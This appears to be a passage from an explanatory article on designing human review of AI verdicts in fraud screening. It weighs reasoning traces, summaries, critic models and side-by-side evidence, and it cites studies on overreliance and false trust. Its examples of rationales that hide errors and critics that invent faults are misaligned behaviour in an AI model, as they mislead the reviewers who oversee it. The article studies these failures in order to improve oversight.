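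Explanations may also mislead more experienced doctors. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and members of the public looked at medical images. The article reports that adding explanations to an AI recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations, because the explanations can be too persuasive.

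### Showing the whole reasoning trace

The screeners at MIT Solve saw short rationales. A firm could instead show its reviewers the model's full reasoning trace, which sometimes contains a mistake that the final rationale leaves out. Suppose a model writes that a customer opened an account in 2025, then counts a payment from 2023 as part of the account's history. A reviewer who reads both lines can see that something is wrong, but might miss it if the final rationale mentions only "a long payment history".

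A 3,000-word reasoning trace takes twelve and a half minutes to read, which is too long for an analyst who has one minute per order. A 150-word summary takes about 38 seconds, but the program that writes it determines which steps the reviewer sees. If another language model writes the summary, it may also obscure the contradiction that would have exposed the error.

A trace can also make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, because a long trace may look like careful work to someone who doesn't check the steps. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) study this risk for reasoning traces, summaries and two-sided explanations in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They start from the fact that language models can't guarantee correct answers, so users have to decide whether to trust the answers they get.

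Searching a trace is more practical than reading all of it. A program could compare every date, amount and name in the trace with the customer's records and highlight any that don't match. The reviewer would then read two or three lines instead of 3,000 words. This would catch wrong facts but not bad judgement, such as treating a harmless change of address as strong evidence of fraud.

### Critiques that point to a fault

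A language model can also look for mistakes in another model's verdict and write reasons against it. For example, it might write, "According to the rationale, this customer has never ordered from Spain, but the account shows two orders from Madrid in June." A reviewer can check this in a few seconds by opening the account.

A critique can make a mistake easy to see, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but only if it names something the reviewer can look up. "The analysis may not fully consider the customer's circumstances" could be true of any decision, so it gives the reviewer nothing specific to check.

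In 2024, OpenAI tested critiques from CriticGPT, a language model it trained to find mistakes in computer code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Code suits this kind of test well because a programmer can often run it and see whether it fails.

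A critic's value depends as much on its false alarms as on the errors it finds. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 100 verdicts, 10 of them wrong, and the critic flags 8 of the wrong verdicts and 18 of the right ones.

| | Wrong verdicts | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Critic objects | 8 | 18 |
| Critic finds nothing | 2 | 72 |

More than two-thirds of the critic's objections are mistaken, but if each takes 30 seconds to read and check, the reviewer spends only 13 minutes and can catch 8 of the 10 errors. Reading a 200-word rationale for each of the 100 verdicts would take 83 minutes.

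That calculation assumes that the reviewer checks every objection properly. Reviewers who find that most objections are mistaken may start to dismiss them all, including the right ones. Others may believe the critic too readily and overturn correct verdicts, since critiques are also persuasive prose. A reviewer who accepted all 26 objections without checking would correct 8 wrong verdicts but overturn 18 right ones. A firm therefore needs to count both kinds of change before it decides that a critic helps.

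A model told to find a fault may produce one for every case, so the designer should let it answer that it found none and require it to quote the record it relies on. A program can then check that the quoted words appear in the record, as in the contract system that Handschuh and colleagues built, and remove any objection that fails the check before a reviewer sees it.

### Evidence for more than one answer

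Another approach is to show people the evidence for each possible answer, without a recommendation, and have them choose. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compares this with two other designs. One group of participants saw a recommendation, and another saw an explanation without a recommendation but could not compare the evidence for different answers.

The third design reduced overreliance compared with giving a recommendation, and the researchers found no sign that it took people longer. However, it led to somewhat more underreliance. When the model was right, people got the answer wrong 24% of the time with the third design, compared with 18% when they saw a recommendation and 41% with the second design. People using the second design also went along with the model's mistakes 54% of the time, although this was less often than people who saw a recommendation.

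Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 80% of the time, the rise in underreliance means about 5.3 fewer correct decisions in every 100. To make up for that, people would have to catch an extra 26 of every 100 model errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, they would have to catch almost an extra 60 of every 100. Evidence for each answer therefore seems better suited to a review band, where the model is unsure, than to cases it nearly always gets right.

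Okoone reports that the screening study also proposes showing reasons both for accepting and for rejecting a project. But a language model asked for three reasons on each side will usually produce three, even if all the good evidence is on one side. Two paragraphs of equal length can then make a one-sided case look balanced. A short list of facts from the record, with no fixed number for each side, would help a reviewer more.

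### Reading time and something to check

The table compares the main forms of text, using invented but plausible lengths and a reading speed of 240 words a minute. The times don't include looking anything up.

| Text on the reviewer's screen | Length | Reading time | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason that cites a record | 15 words | 4 seconds | Whether the record exists and belongs to this customer |
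| A critique that names one fault | 40 words | 10 seconds | Whether the fault is real |
| Facts for and against, with sources | 120 words | 30 seconds | Each fact, but not how much weight it deserves |
| A rationale for the verdict | 200 words | 50 seconds | Only the facts it happens to mention |
| A full reasoning trace | 3,000 words | 12.5 minutes | Each written step, if there is time |

The shortest texts are the easiest for a fraud team to check, but they also cover the least. A reason that cites a stolen-card report gives no information about the rest of the order, and a critic that finds no fault may have missed one. A longer rationale can be useful when a senior analyst has half an hour to investigate an unusual case, because the analyst can use its claims to decide where to look.

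It may also matter when reviewers see the text. In interviews after the screening experiment, several MIT Solve screeners asked to form their own opinion before they saw GPT-4's. The apartment-price experiments support this idea, since people who made their own estimate first were no longer misled by seeing the model's calculation. But forming an opinion first takes extra time, and Lane and colleagues acknowledge that it would require more effort for every application. A firm could limit the extra work by asking for a first opinion only in the review band, and by showing the written reasons only when the reviewer and the model disagree.
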